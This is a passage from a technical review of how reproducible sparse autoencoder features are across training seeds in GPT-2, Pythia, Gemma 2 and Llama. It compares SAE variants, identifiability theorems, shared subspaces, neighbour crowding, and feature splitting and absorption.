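All nine settings have both stable and unstable features, but the proportions vary widely. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features is seven times as high at layer 4 as at layer 10. It also falls with depth in Gemma 2, but in Pythia it stops falling after layer 7. For MLP outputs in Pythia-160M, by contrast, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

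Small differences in the table mean little. For GPT-2 at layer 7, the table lists 8.0% of features as unstable and 44.7% as stable, while the figures in the main experiment were 9.8% and 52.2% for the same model, layer and dictionary size. Fewer comparison runs could explain the gap by making the classification of features near the cut-offs less precise, but this is a guess.

The Gemma 2 results also complicate Paulo and Belrose's claim that SAEs diverge as scale increases. Gemma 2 2B is more than ten times as large as GPT-2 or Pythia-160M, yet at equal dictionary size it has the highest share of stable features. The Llama experiment used a larger model and a larger dictionary than the Pythia experiment, so the drop from 42% to 30% can't be attributed to model size alone.

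### Rare and frequent features

Features that fire rarely tend to be less reproducible. Song and colleagues matched the features of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often they fire:

| Activations per million tokens | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation | Feature pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 127 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2,542 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 10,013 |
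| 1,200–26,700 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 3,548 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 33 |

Mean similarity rises steadily with feature frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. The large standard deviations among rare features show that some match closely and others do not match at all. Most of the disagreement between the two dictionaries comes from features of ordinary frequency. If disagreement is measured as the total shortfall from a perfect similarity of 1, the 10,013 pairs in the middle row account for about 60% of it and the 127 rarest pairs for about 2%.

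The way Song and colleagues measure frequency probably exaggerates the trend, because they assign each pair the lower of its two features' frequencies. If a feature has no real counterpart, the matching algorithm pairs it with an unrelated leftover, and the lower of two unrelated frequencies tends to be small. Poorly matched pairs therefore shift towards the rare end of the table. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this problem by using each feature's own frequency, and still found that stable features fired about two and a half times as often as unstable ones on average.

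Paulo and Belrose also used each feature's own frequency, but they did not find that more frequent features were steadily more likely to have a counterpart. Many features without a counterpart fired more often than features that appeared in every run. Frequency is therefore a poor substitute for a second training run for checking whether a particular feature will recur.

Synthetic data show how low frequency could cause instability. Song and colleagues generated samples from 800 known features in ten groups, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs with only 80 features. The number of SAE features for a group grew roughly as the group's probability to the power 1.34, so a group twice as common got about 2.5 times as many. Rare groups got few features, and the SAEs recovered them poorly. In a larger version with 400,000 known features and 1,000 SAE features, similarity between runs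 also rose with frequency.

In a real model, a feature's frequency is hard to separate from its content. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe what activates each feature. Among reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of those for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 classified 100 new ones as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy. Features for fragments of spelling may be unstable because they are rare, because of what they detect, or both.

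### Which SAE variants are most reproducible

The studies disagree about architecture. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, and report that the difference remained when they controlled for sparsity. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, also had more overlap than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ranking of ReLU and TopK on GPT-2 and measured reconstruction quality as well. All SAEs in their comparison had 16,384 features:

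| SAE variant | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
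| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK is a variant that trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

At about 60 active features per token, the ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features, but its explained variance is 0.06 lower than TopK's. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off between stability and reconstruction. Worse reconstruction does not fully explain ReLU's advantage in stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 have nearly the same explained variance (0.856 and 0.862), but 76.4% of the ReLU SAE's features are stable, compared with 61.9% for TopK. The ReLU SAE uses almost three times as many active features per token to reach that explained variance. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK, with a smaller increase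 in active features. At an explained variance of 0.902, 3.8% of its features are unstable, about a third of the TopK share, and it uses 93 active features instead of 80.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking of ReLU and TopK. They trained seven SAE variants on Pythia-160M with three seeds each, and on Gemma 2 2B with two seeds and a dictionary four times as large. The P-Anneal variant is a ReLU SAE whose penalty gradually changes from L1 towards a count of active features. The scores are PW-MCC, the mean similarity under the best one-to-one matching.

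| SAE variant | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK ranks first on both models and ReLU last. Song and colleagues see no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency in the settings they studied. On synthetic data with 16 known features, TopK reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true dictionary, while the ReLU SAE peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63. However, the synthetic data favor TopK because the SAE's $k$ matched the number of features in each sample. They may also disadvantage ReLU, because about half of the coefficients are negative and ReLU activations can't be negative.

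### Why the rankings conflict

The difference between counting matches above a threshold and averaging similarities is unlikely to explain the reversal. The average of non-negative similarities equals the area under the curve that plots the share of features above each threshold from 0 to 1, so a variant with more matches at every threshold must also have the higher average. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that ReLU stayed ahead of TopK throughout. This is strong evidence but not proof, because they plotted the shares of stable and unstable features rather than all matches. Paulo and Belrose computed both kinds of score for TopK SAEs and found that the two moved together when they changed the dictionary size, $k$ or the training length.

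Dead features, which never fire, are a more promising explanation. Training hardly changes the decoder vector of a feature that has stopped firing, so its similarity to a partner in another run should be close to chance. Song and colleagues report more dead features in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs than in the TopK and Gated ones, and they include dead features in the average. About half of the ReLU dictionary would have to be dead to lower its average to 0.47, if its other features were as consistent as the TopK dictionary, at 0.82, and its dead ones scored the chance value for this size, about 0.14.

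A ReLU SAE can have that large a share of dead features, since about 44% were dead in the one from Braun and colleagues. In their GPT-2 experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that gives dead features a chance to recover. Only 0.3% of their ReLU features counted as unstable, and dead features normally would, so hardly any can have been dead. The ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues had more dead features than their TopK SAEs, and this lowered the ReLU SAEs' score. Whether it accounts for the whole gap is conjecture until someone recomputes the averages for living features only.

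The choice of hyperparameters may add to the problem. For each variant, Song and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK setting was the smallest $k$ they tried, $k = 20$, and the best ReLU setting was the strongest penalty. Both variants might therefore have scored higher than the table shows with settings outside the range. A stronger penalty can also kill features. At layer 6 of GPT-2, Braun and colleagues found 26,000 live features with a penalty of 4 and 21,000 with a penalty of 6. Finding the most consistent ReLU setting therefore requires balancing sparser codes against more dead features, a problem that TopK largely avoids.

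Because of this selection, Song and colleagues also did not compare the variants at equal sparsity. Their TopK result benefits from a small $k$, since TopK features become less reproducible as $k$ grows. In the GPT-2 figures, however, this effect is too small to reverse the ranking. Reducing $k$ from 80 to 32 raised the stable share of TopK features from 49.9% to 61.9%, still well below the 76.4% for the ReLU SAE with 91 active features. Unequal sparsity probably contributes to the conflict but does not fully explain it, unless Pythia behaves very differently from GPT-2.

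The studies may disagree about ReLU and TopK SAEs because they used different models. Both comparisons that favour ReLU used GPT-2, and those that favour TopK used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2. Gerasimov and colleagues found similar shares of stable TopK features at layer 7 in GPT-2 (44.7%) and Pythia-160M (51.3%), so if the model matters, it probably matters through its effect on the ReLU SAEs. The training data also differed. Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens of web text, and Song and colleagues used 500 million tokens from the Pile, a mixed text collection.

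In the ICLR version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK may be less stable because its discontinuity makes training more sensitive to the seed. A tiny change in the input can move a feature out of the top $k$ and drop its activation from a large value to zero. They did not test this explanation, and the GPT-2 comparison gives it mixed support. JumpReLU is also discontinuous, and at about 30 active features it is about as stable as TopK, with a stable share of 62.4% compared with 61.9%. At about 60 active features, however, JumpReLU's unstable share is a third of TopK's, so discontinuity alone can't explain TopK's instability.

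Training ReLU and TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M with the same code and equal sparsity, and scoring living features separately, would settle most of these questions. Until then, a claim that one variant is more reproducible holds only for the model and training procedure used to test it. The ReLU advantage on GPT-2 comes from better-matched comparisons, while the ranking by Song and colleagues covers more variants and two other models.

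## Why equally good dictionaries contain different features

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective allow only one solution, up to the order and scale of its features. Sparse dictionaries can be identifiable even with far more features than the activations have dimensions, but the proofs require strict conditions. Most explanations of seed dependence amount to claims about which of these conditions real SAEs violate.

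### When only one dictionary fits the data

Suppose each activation vector combines at most $k$ of $F$ true features, so that $x = Af$. The columns of $A$ are the features, and the code $f$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. The spark condition requires that two different codes never produce the same activation vector:

$$Af = Af' \implies f = f' \quad \text{for all } f, f' \text{ with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

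Equivalently, no set of $2k$ or fewer features is linearly dependent. The small dictionary used earlier, with $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$, meets this condition at $k = 1$ because no two of its features lie on the same line. It fails at $k = 2$ because the vector $(1.6, 0.8)$ equals both $a + c$ and $1.6a + 0.8b$, and no amount of data can determine which code is right.

The uniqueness theorem comes from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*. They showed that there is a set of

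$$N = k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

codes with the following property. If $A$ satisfies the spark condition, any other dictionary of $F$ features that reproduces the resulting activations with at most $k$ active features is the same as $A$, apart from order and scale. In the version that Song and colleagues apply to SAEs, both dictionaries must satisfy the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer need it only for the dictionary that generated the data.

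The proof works by counting. Each set of $k$ features spans a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the data include enough samples from each set that at least $k of them must also share a set of active features in the rival dictionary. Those $k$ samples span the subspace, so both dictionaries contain the same subspaces. The intersections of these subspaces then determine the individual features. With $k = 2$, for example, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 only in the line of feature 1.

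Song and colleagues list three requirements for a TopK SAE:

- At most $k$ features are active on each input, which TopK enforces.
- The reconstruction error is zero or nearly zero on data that include the samples required by the theorem.
- The encoder returns the code $f$, at least approximately, when it receives $Af$. This is the round-trip property.

An exact round trip guarantees the spark condition. If $Af = Af'$, the encoder receives the same input and returns the same code, so $f = f'$.

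For $F = 16$ and $k = 3$ there are 560 possible sets of active features, and the theorem asks for $3 \cdot 560^2 = 940{,}800$ samples. In the experiment of Song and colleagues with these sizes, TopK SAEs reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true dictionary with only 50,000 samples. The sample count is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer also proved a version for random data, which comes much closer to this result. If the active features and their strengths are random,

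$$N = \frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom{F}{k}$$

samples give a unique solution with probability at least $1 - \beta$. Here that is $2{,}240/\beta$, so 50,000 samples suffice with a probability of about 95%. Hillar and Sommer draw the strengths from a uniform distribution and Song and colleagues from a Gaussian, a difference that is unlikely to matter.

### Why the guarantee does not reach real SAEs

At realistic sizes, even the smaller sample count is out of reach. A dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active has about $10^{180}$ possible sets of active features, while SAE training typically uses around a billion tokens. Nobody can check whether a data set contains enough of the right samples either, because that depends on the true codes, which are hidden. Testing the spark condition directly would mean checking every set of 128 features. Reconstruction is also far from perfect. The TopK SAEs that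 Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 with 64 active features left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not proof that the dictionary is unique.

The round trip can't be exact in a standard SAE. The encoder computes each activation as a linear function of the input, and TopK leaves the selected values unchanged. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the encoder returns the right value for feature 1 at every strength of feature 2 only if feature 1's encoder vector is perpendicular to feature 2's decoder vector. The same would have to hold for every pair of features, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise suspect that the encoder is too simple to find the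 solutions that identifiability proofs apply to.

Nelson and colleagues replace the uncheckable condition with one that a researcher can measure. The classical restricted isometry property requires that a sparse code and its reconstruction have nearly the same length:

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $\delta$ a small tolerance. It must hold for every possible combination of $k$ features. The approximate version covers only combinations that occur in the data, namely the features active on either of two inputs. Nelson and colleagues prove that the codes are then nearly unique, although only for that distribution of inputs.

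They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. For example, one encoder could represent the vector $(1.6, 0.8)$ with $a$ and $c$, and another with $a$ and $b$. Two SAEs with a perfect PW-MCC could therefore still activate different features on the same sentence.

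Other theorems relax different assumptions:

- *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the solution is unique when the true features are so rare that almost every input contains just one.
- *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers an unknown number of features and identifies the smallest set that explains the data.
- Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let the size of the rival dictionary vary. If every combination of $K$ true features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no rival can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$.

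Peng and colleagues' theorem does not cover dictionaries that are larger than the true one and equally sparse. This gap matters because extra features are one reason dictionaries differ between runs.

### Training can end at different solutions

A uniqueness theorem describes the best solution, but gradient descent may not find it. The training loss of an SAE is not convex, so a mixture of two good solutions can be worse than either. For example, one dictionary might have the features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another the same features in reverse order. Their average contains $(0.5, 0.5)$ twice and can reconstruct neither $(1, 0)$ nor $(0, 1)$, so its loss is higher than that of the two equally good dictionaries.

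This hill is harmless because the solutions on both sides contain the same features, but other hills separate dictionaries with different features. If one learned feature covers two true features early in training, separating them may require a series of small changes that at first increase the error. In that case, gradient descent leaves the merged feature in place, and whether the merger happened may depend on the initial weights. As Nelson and colleagues point out, finding the best sparse code is computationally intractable in general even when the dictionary is fixed, and an SAE has to learn the dictionary and the code together.

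Non-convexity explains why different runs can end at different solutions, but not why some features reappear in nearly all of 95 other runs and others in almost none. Explaining that difference requires comparing the features themselves.

### Too many features or too few

Nobody knows the size of the true dictionary, and an SAE's dictionary almost never matches it. Song and colleagues studied dictionaries that were too small and too large, using synthetic data in which all true features were equally common and eight were active in each sample.

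| SAE features | True features | Similarity to the true dictionary | Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the earlier example, surplus features lowered the agreement between runs of the SAE with 160 features. When Song and colleagues ranked its features by similarity to their nearest true feature, the similarity stayed high far beyond the 80th. The SAE had therefore used its surplus features for near-copies of true features. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity, because small differences decide which near-copies a run contains or which ones the matching pairs. Two near-copies can agree less with each other than with the true feature. If each has a cosine of 0.9 with the true feature but they deviate from it in perpendicular directions, their cosine with each other is only $0.9 \cdot 0.9 = 0.81$.

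With too few features, the SAE has to omit true features or merge several into one. Since all 800 are equally common, many of these compromises fit the data equally well, and different runs learn different ones. Both scores fall, so low agreement here also indicates poor recovery. A low PW-MCC alone is not enough to tell which of the two situations applies.

The same SAE can have surplus features for some subjects and too few for others, because its capacity is divided unevenly among them. In the earlier experiment with ten groups of true features, the formula that Song and colleagues fitted gives the most common group about 36 of the SAE's 80 features and the rarest fewer than two. A larger SAE could have surplus features for common subjects and still have too few for rare ones.

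Peng and colleagues derived which features an undersized dictionary should recover. Let $p_i$ be the probability that true feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible contains a close approximation of feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

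where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the size of either dictionary. The reason is that a dictionary made up of the $m$ most common features fails only on the rest, so the best possible loss is at most proportional to $T(m)$. A dictionary that misrepresented a much more common feature would have too high a loss. Since this holds for every near-optimal dictionary, two runs that both reach a low enough loss must share the common features, even if they stop at different solutions.

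The guarantee is weak in practice. If frequencies fall as a power law with exponent 2, it covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, with an unknown constant. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, $\sqrt{m}$ is 128. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of features than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also assumes a well-chosen number of active features. Still, it helps explain why Song and colleagues found that reproducibility rose with feature frequency on Pythia-160M.

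Frequency can't be the whole explanation, since Paulo and Belrose also found frequent features without a counterpart. The theorem allows for these exceptions because it assumes that every true feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. Features that violate this assumption can be common and still lack a unique direction.

### Features that share a subspace

The simplest example is a parent and a child feature, such as music and jazz. Suppose the music feature is active whenever the jazz feature is. Peng and colleagues show that for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

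$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1),$$

where $z_1$ and $a_1$ are the activation and direction of the music feature, and $z_2$ and $a_2$ those of the jazz feature. Both sides are the same vector, with the same number of active features, and each feature is active on the same inputs as before. However, the direction of the jazz feature has changed. If the two directions were originally perpendicular, $\lambda = 1$ turns the jazz feature by 45 degrees, to a cosine of 0.71 with its old direction, and $\lambda = 2$ lowers the cosine to 0.45. A comparison of decoder vectors would then count the two versions as different features. Peng and colleagues therefore prove only that such dictionaries agree on when the features are active, not on their directions.

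The ambiguity is greater when activations fill a whole plane. The point $(3, 1)$ has coordinates 3 and 1 on the usual axes, and about 2.83 and −1.41 on axes rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise. Both descriptions are exact and use two numbers. Since SAE activations are usually non-negative, an SAE needs at least three directions to cover a plane, for example at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point is then a non-negative combination of two neighbouring directions. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees gives an equally good set, but the cosine between each direction and the nearest one in the other set is only 0.5, so none would count as a match.

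Sparsity can remove this freedom if the data have a suitable shape. For example, if most points lie close to three directions, one active feature is enough for each point, so sparse training favors those directions. But every rotation is equally good when points are spread evenly over the plane. The spark condition also fails once the plane contains three features, since any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

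Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of such shared subspaces among the unstable features of GPT-2, which reappear in at most 5% of other runs. They first measured effective rank, a count of the dimensions that a set of vectors really uses. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of decoder vectors and $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, it is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\right).$$

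The effective rank is 2 when there are two equal singular values, and close to 1 when one value dominates. In sets of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 81% for stable features. The figure was 59% for features that reappear in at most 1% of runs.

They then tested whether different runs place their unstable features in the same subspace. For runs $a$ and $s$, let $X^{(s)}$ be the matrix of unstable decoder vectors in run $s$ and $P^{(a)}(r)$ the projection onto the $r$ main directions of the unstable features in run $a$. The cross-seed fit is

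$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P^{(a)}(r)\,X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2},$$

the fraction of the vectors' total squared length that the other run's subspace captures. Over all pairs of 96 runs, the result was close to what the subspace from a feature set's own run captured. A random subspace would already capture about $r/768$ of the squared length, so the agreement is most informative when $r$ is small. A simple classifier gave similar evidence. It learned to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run and worked almost equally well in another, with an F1 score of about 0.7 (1 would be perfect). Unstable features thus occupy similar regions in every run even though the individual vectors differ.

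These regions still have far more dimensions than a plane. An effective rank of 65% is about 500 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable features. The measurements are compatible with many small shared subspaces inside the larger space, but they don't isolate any.

To show that shared subspaces can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary with 80 ordinary features in 32 dimensions and 20 features that lay in one plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly, but features from the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 25%. The subspaces that different runs learned for the plane were more similar than expected by chance. The pattern was the same for other subspace dimensions and sparsity levels.

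Rotation within the plane is probably not the full cause of the 25%. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 about a quarter of the time, so an SAE with 20 random features in the plane would almost certainly match any given direction. Either the trained SAEs had only a few features in the plane, or those features also pointed partly out of it. Chance matches are much rarer in higher dimensions, and two random directions in a ten-dimensional subspace reach 0.7 less than 1% of the time. Basis ambiguity should therefore produce the most mismatches where a subspace has many dimensions and few features to cover them.

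A further test on the synthetic data suggests that the training method is partly responsible for the ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted the contributions of the stable features, which left an estimate of a single true feature from the plane. Clustering these estimates brought the learned directions considerably closer to the true ones, so the data contained information about the individual features that ordinary training had not used. However, the method requires knowing how many such features exist, and retraining the encoder around the corrected directions did not improve reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that they have not proved that every unstable feature in a real model arises from a shared subspace.

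### Curved concepts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest that such subspaces may arise when a language model represents a continuously varying concept along a curve or surface (a manifold) rather than as a single direction. They found manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. Moving an activation along the manifold from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the manifold's shape affects behaviour.

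An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. A small group of features can span the subspace that contains the manifold, with all of them active at every point. Or each feature can cover one stretch of the manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. One run might divide the circle of weekdays into Monday–Tuesday, Wednesday–Thursday and so on, while another divides it into Tuesday–Wednesday, Thursday–Friday and so on. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the circle equally well, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that being able to divide a manifold in different ways is one reason features are unstable between seeds.

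In Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic tests, sparsity determined how the SAEs represented manifolds. The data mixed known manifolds in 128 dimensions, and the SAEs had 512 features. With about four active features per input, small groups of features captured whole manifolds. With more, many redundant features were active on each point, and individual features lost their specificity. The manifolds could still be recovered by grouping features based on whether they tended to activate together or exclude each other. If this also works on real models, groups of features may be reproducible even where single features are not.

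### Crowded features are more stable

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with many close neighbours were more stable than those with few. They had expected the opposite, which might be the case if shared subspaces were the main cause of instability, since features with many close neighbours seem to have the most room to rotate.

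The experiment used TopK SAEs with 8,192 features, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds and the same data in the same order. A feature counted as stable if both other runs contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and as unstable if neither did. Features with a match in only one were excluded. The aim was to predict this label from a single run, using a logistic regression on six statistics. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one; guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for 64 active features and a billion training tokens.

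| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Loss if removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Mean cosine with the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same SAE | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Increase in error without the feature, on tokens where it is active | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average strength when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
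| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which the feature is active | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | Constant added before TopK | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Together, the six statistics reached 0.869. Crowding was the best single predictor, while frequency added nothing to the other five. Reconstruction contribution scored high alone, but removing it from the full set caused only a small loss, which means that the other statistics carry much of the same information.

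Crowding and the stability label both depend on decoder cosines, so their association could be an artefact of how densely the vectors are packed. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the other run's whole dictionary, which preserves all cosines within it but removes any correspondence with the first run's dictionary. After the rotation, no feature had a match above 0.7, so they labelled the features with the best matches as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50).

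The rotation test does not rule out the possibility that a feature in a crowded region matches a neighbour of its true counterpart because many vectors are close by. Lim and colleagues therefore compared activations on the same tokens. Stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90. The median was at most 0.03 for the second-best match, the nearest neighbour in the same SAE and a random feature of equal frequency. Agreement was highest among the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 among the most isolated. When a match also required a correlation of at least 0.5 in both other runs, the classifier's AUROC was practically unchanged at 0.872.

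The classifier also works on other models. After training on Pythia-70M, it reached 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, close to the 0.852 and 0.831 of classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 it reached 0.772, compared with 0.823 for GPT-2's own classifier, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's averages and spreads. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. Transfer between stages of training was also poor. A classifier trained on SAEs that had seen 50 million tokens scored at most 0.697 on SAEs trained on a billion. Someone with a single published SAE can use the method to help decide which features to check first, but not to establish that a particular feature would recur. All the runs shared the same data order, which probably makes features easier to match.

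Lim and colleagues see their activation test as evidence against the subspace explanation, because the matches are the same features and not arbitrary directions in a shared region. That conclusion holds for the stable features, the only ones the test covers. Gerasimov and colleagues make their claim about unstable features, which could still be different bases of the same subspace.

The two findings are also less contradictory than they seem, because a set of features can have a low effective rank without being close together. About 1,600 features are unstable in the main GPT-2 experiment. By the estimate used earlier for random dictionaries, the best cosine among 1,600 random directions in 500 dimensions is about 0.17, almost the same as the 0.16 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Unstable features can therefore share a smaller subspace and still be far apart, and other runs would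 then rarely contain a close match by chance.

The synthetic plane is harder to reconcile with the crowding result. Its 20 true features are extremely crowded, but SAEs fail to reproduce them, whereas crowded features in Pythia and GPT-2 tend to recur. The plane may be a poor model of typical unstable features. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts to which every run devotes many features, while isolated features are more often accidents of initialisation. This would explain why crowding correlates with stability, but it conflicts with the idea that unstable features mostly reflect reproducible structure. Neither group measured crowding and subspace overlap on the same features. Doing so for the unstable features of the 96 GPT-2 SAEs would show whether they are isolated vectors or belong to small shared subspaces that cannot be detected from the overall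 rank.

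## The effect of dictionary size and sparsity

Dictionary size affects which features an SAE learns and how well two runs with the same settings agree. In a TopK SAE, so does the number $k$ of active features per token. A larger dictionary tends to divide the same activations into finer categories, so a feature from a small SAE can be missing from a large one even when both reconstruct the activations well.

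### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one. The standard example is base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a feature that was active on base64 text in general. A larger SAE had three features instead: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text (described in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). A one-to-one matching can pair the broad feature with only one of these three, so the other two look like disagreements.

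Feature absorption happens within a single dictionary. Paulo and Belrose cite an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which one feature represents words that start with L and another represents the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the general feature may fail to activate.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the studied model represents "lion" as $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $a$ for the initial L and $b$ for the rest of the meaning. Two features with decoder vectors $a$ and $b$ reconstruct the token exactly, each with an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. Training can instead turn the "lion" feature's decoder vector from $b$ to $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$. That feature then reconstructs the token exactly on its own with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The general feature drops to zero on "lion" but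 stays active on "lamp" and "ladder". Someone who labels the general feature from its strongest examples would still call it "starts with L" and miss the exception.

### Moving features between small and large SAEs

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size yields canonical features, which they define as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304 features, and compared two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

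Their first method, SAE stitching, relies on the fact that an SAE's output is a sum of separate contributions. A stitched SAE combines chosen features from a small SAE (the set $S$) and a large one (the set $L$):

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i + \sum_{j \in L} z'_j d'_j,$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the activations, $d_i$ and $d'_j$ the decoder vectors, and $b$ a weighted average of the two decoder biases. If adding a feature from the large SAE lowers the small SAE's reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the small SAE lacked. If the error rises, the sum now counts the same information twice.

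Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort the features by decoder similarity. In GPT-2, features whose highest cosine similarity with the small dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and those above 0.7 tended to raise it. They call the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents, which are in effect new versions of features the small SAE already had. For the Gemma SAEs, the threshold was 0.4. This difference matters for seed comparisons because Gerasimov and colleagues took their threshold of 0.7 from this work and normally apply it to every model, but on Gemma a cosine of 0.5 may already indicate features with much the same function.

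Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Adding all the unmatched features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so the unmatched features account for roughly half of the gap.

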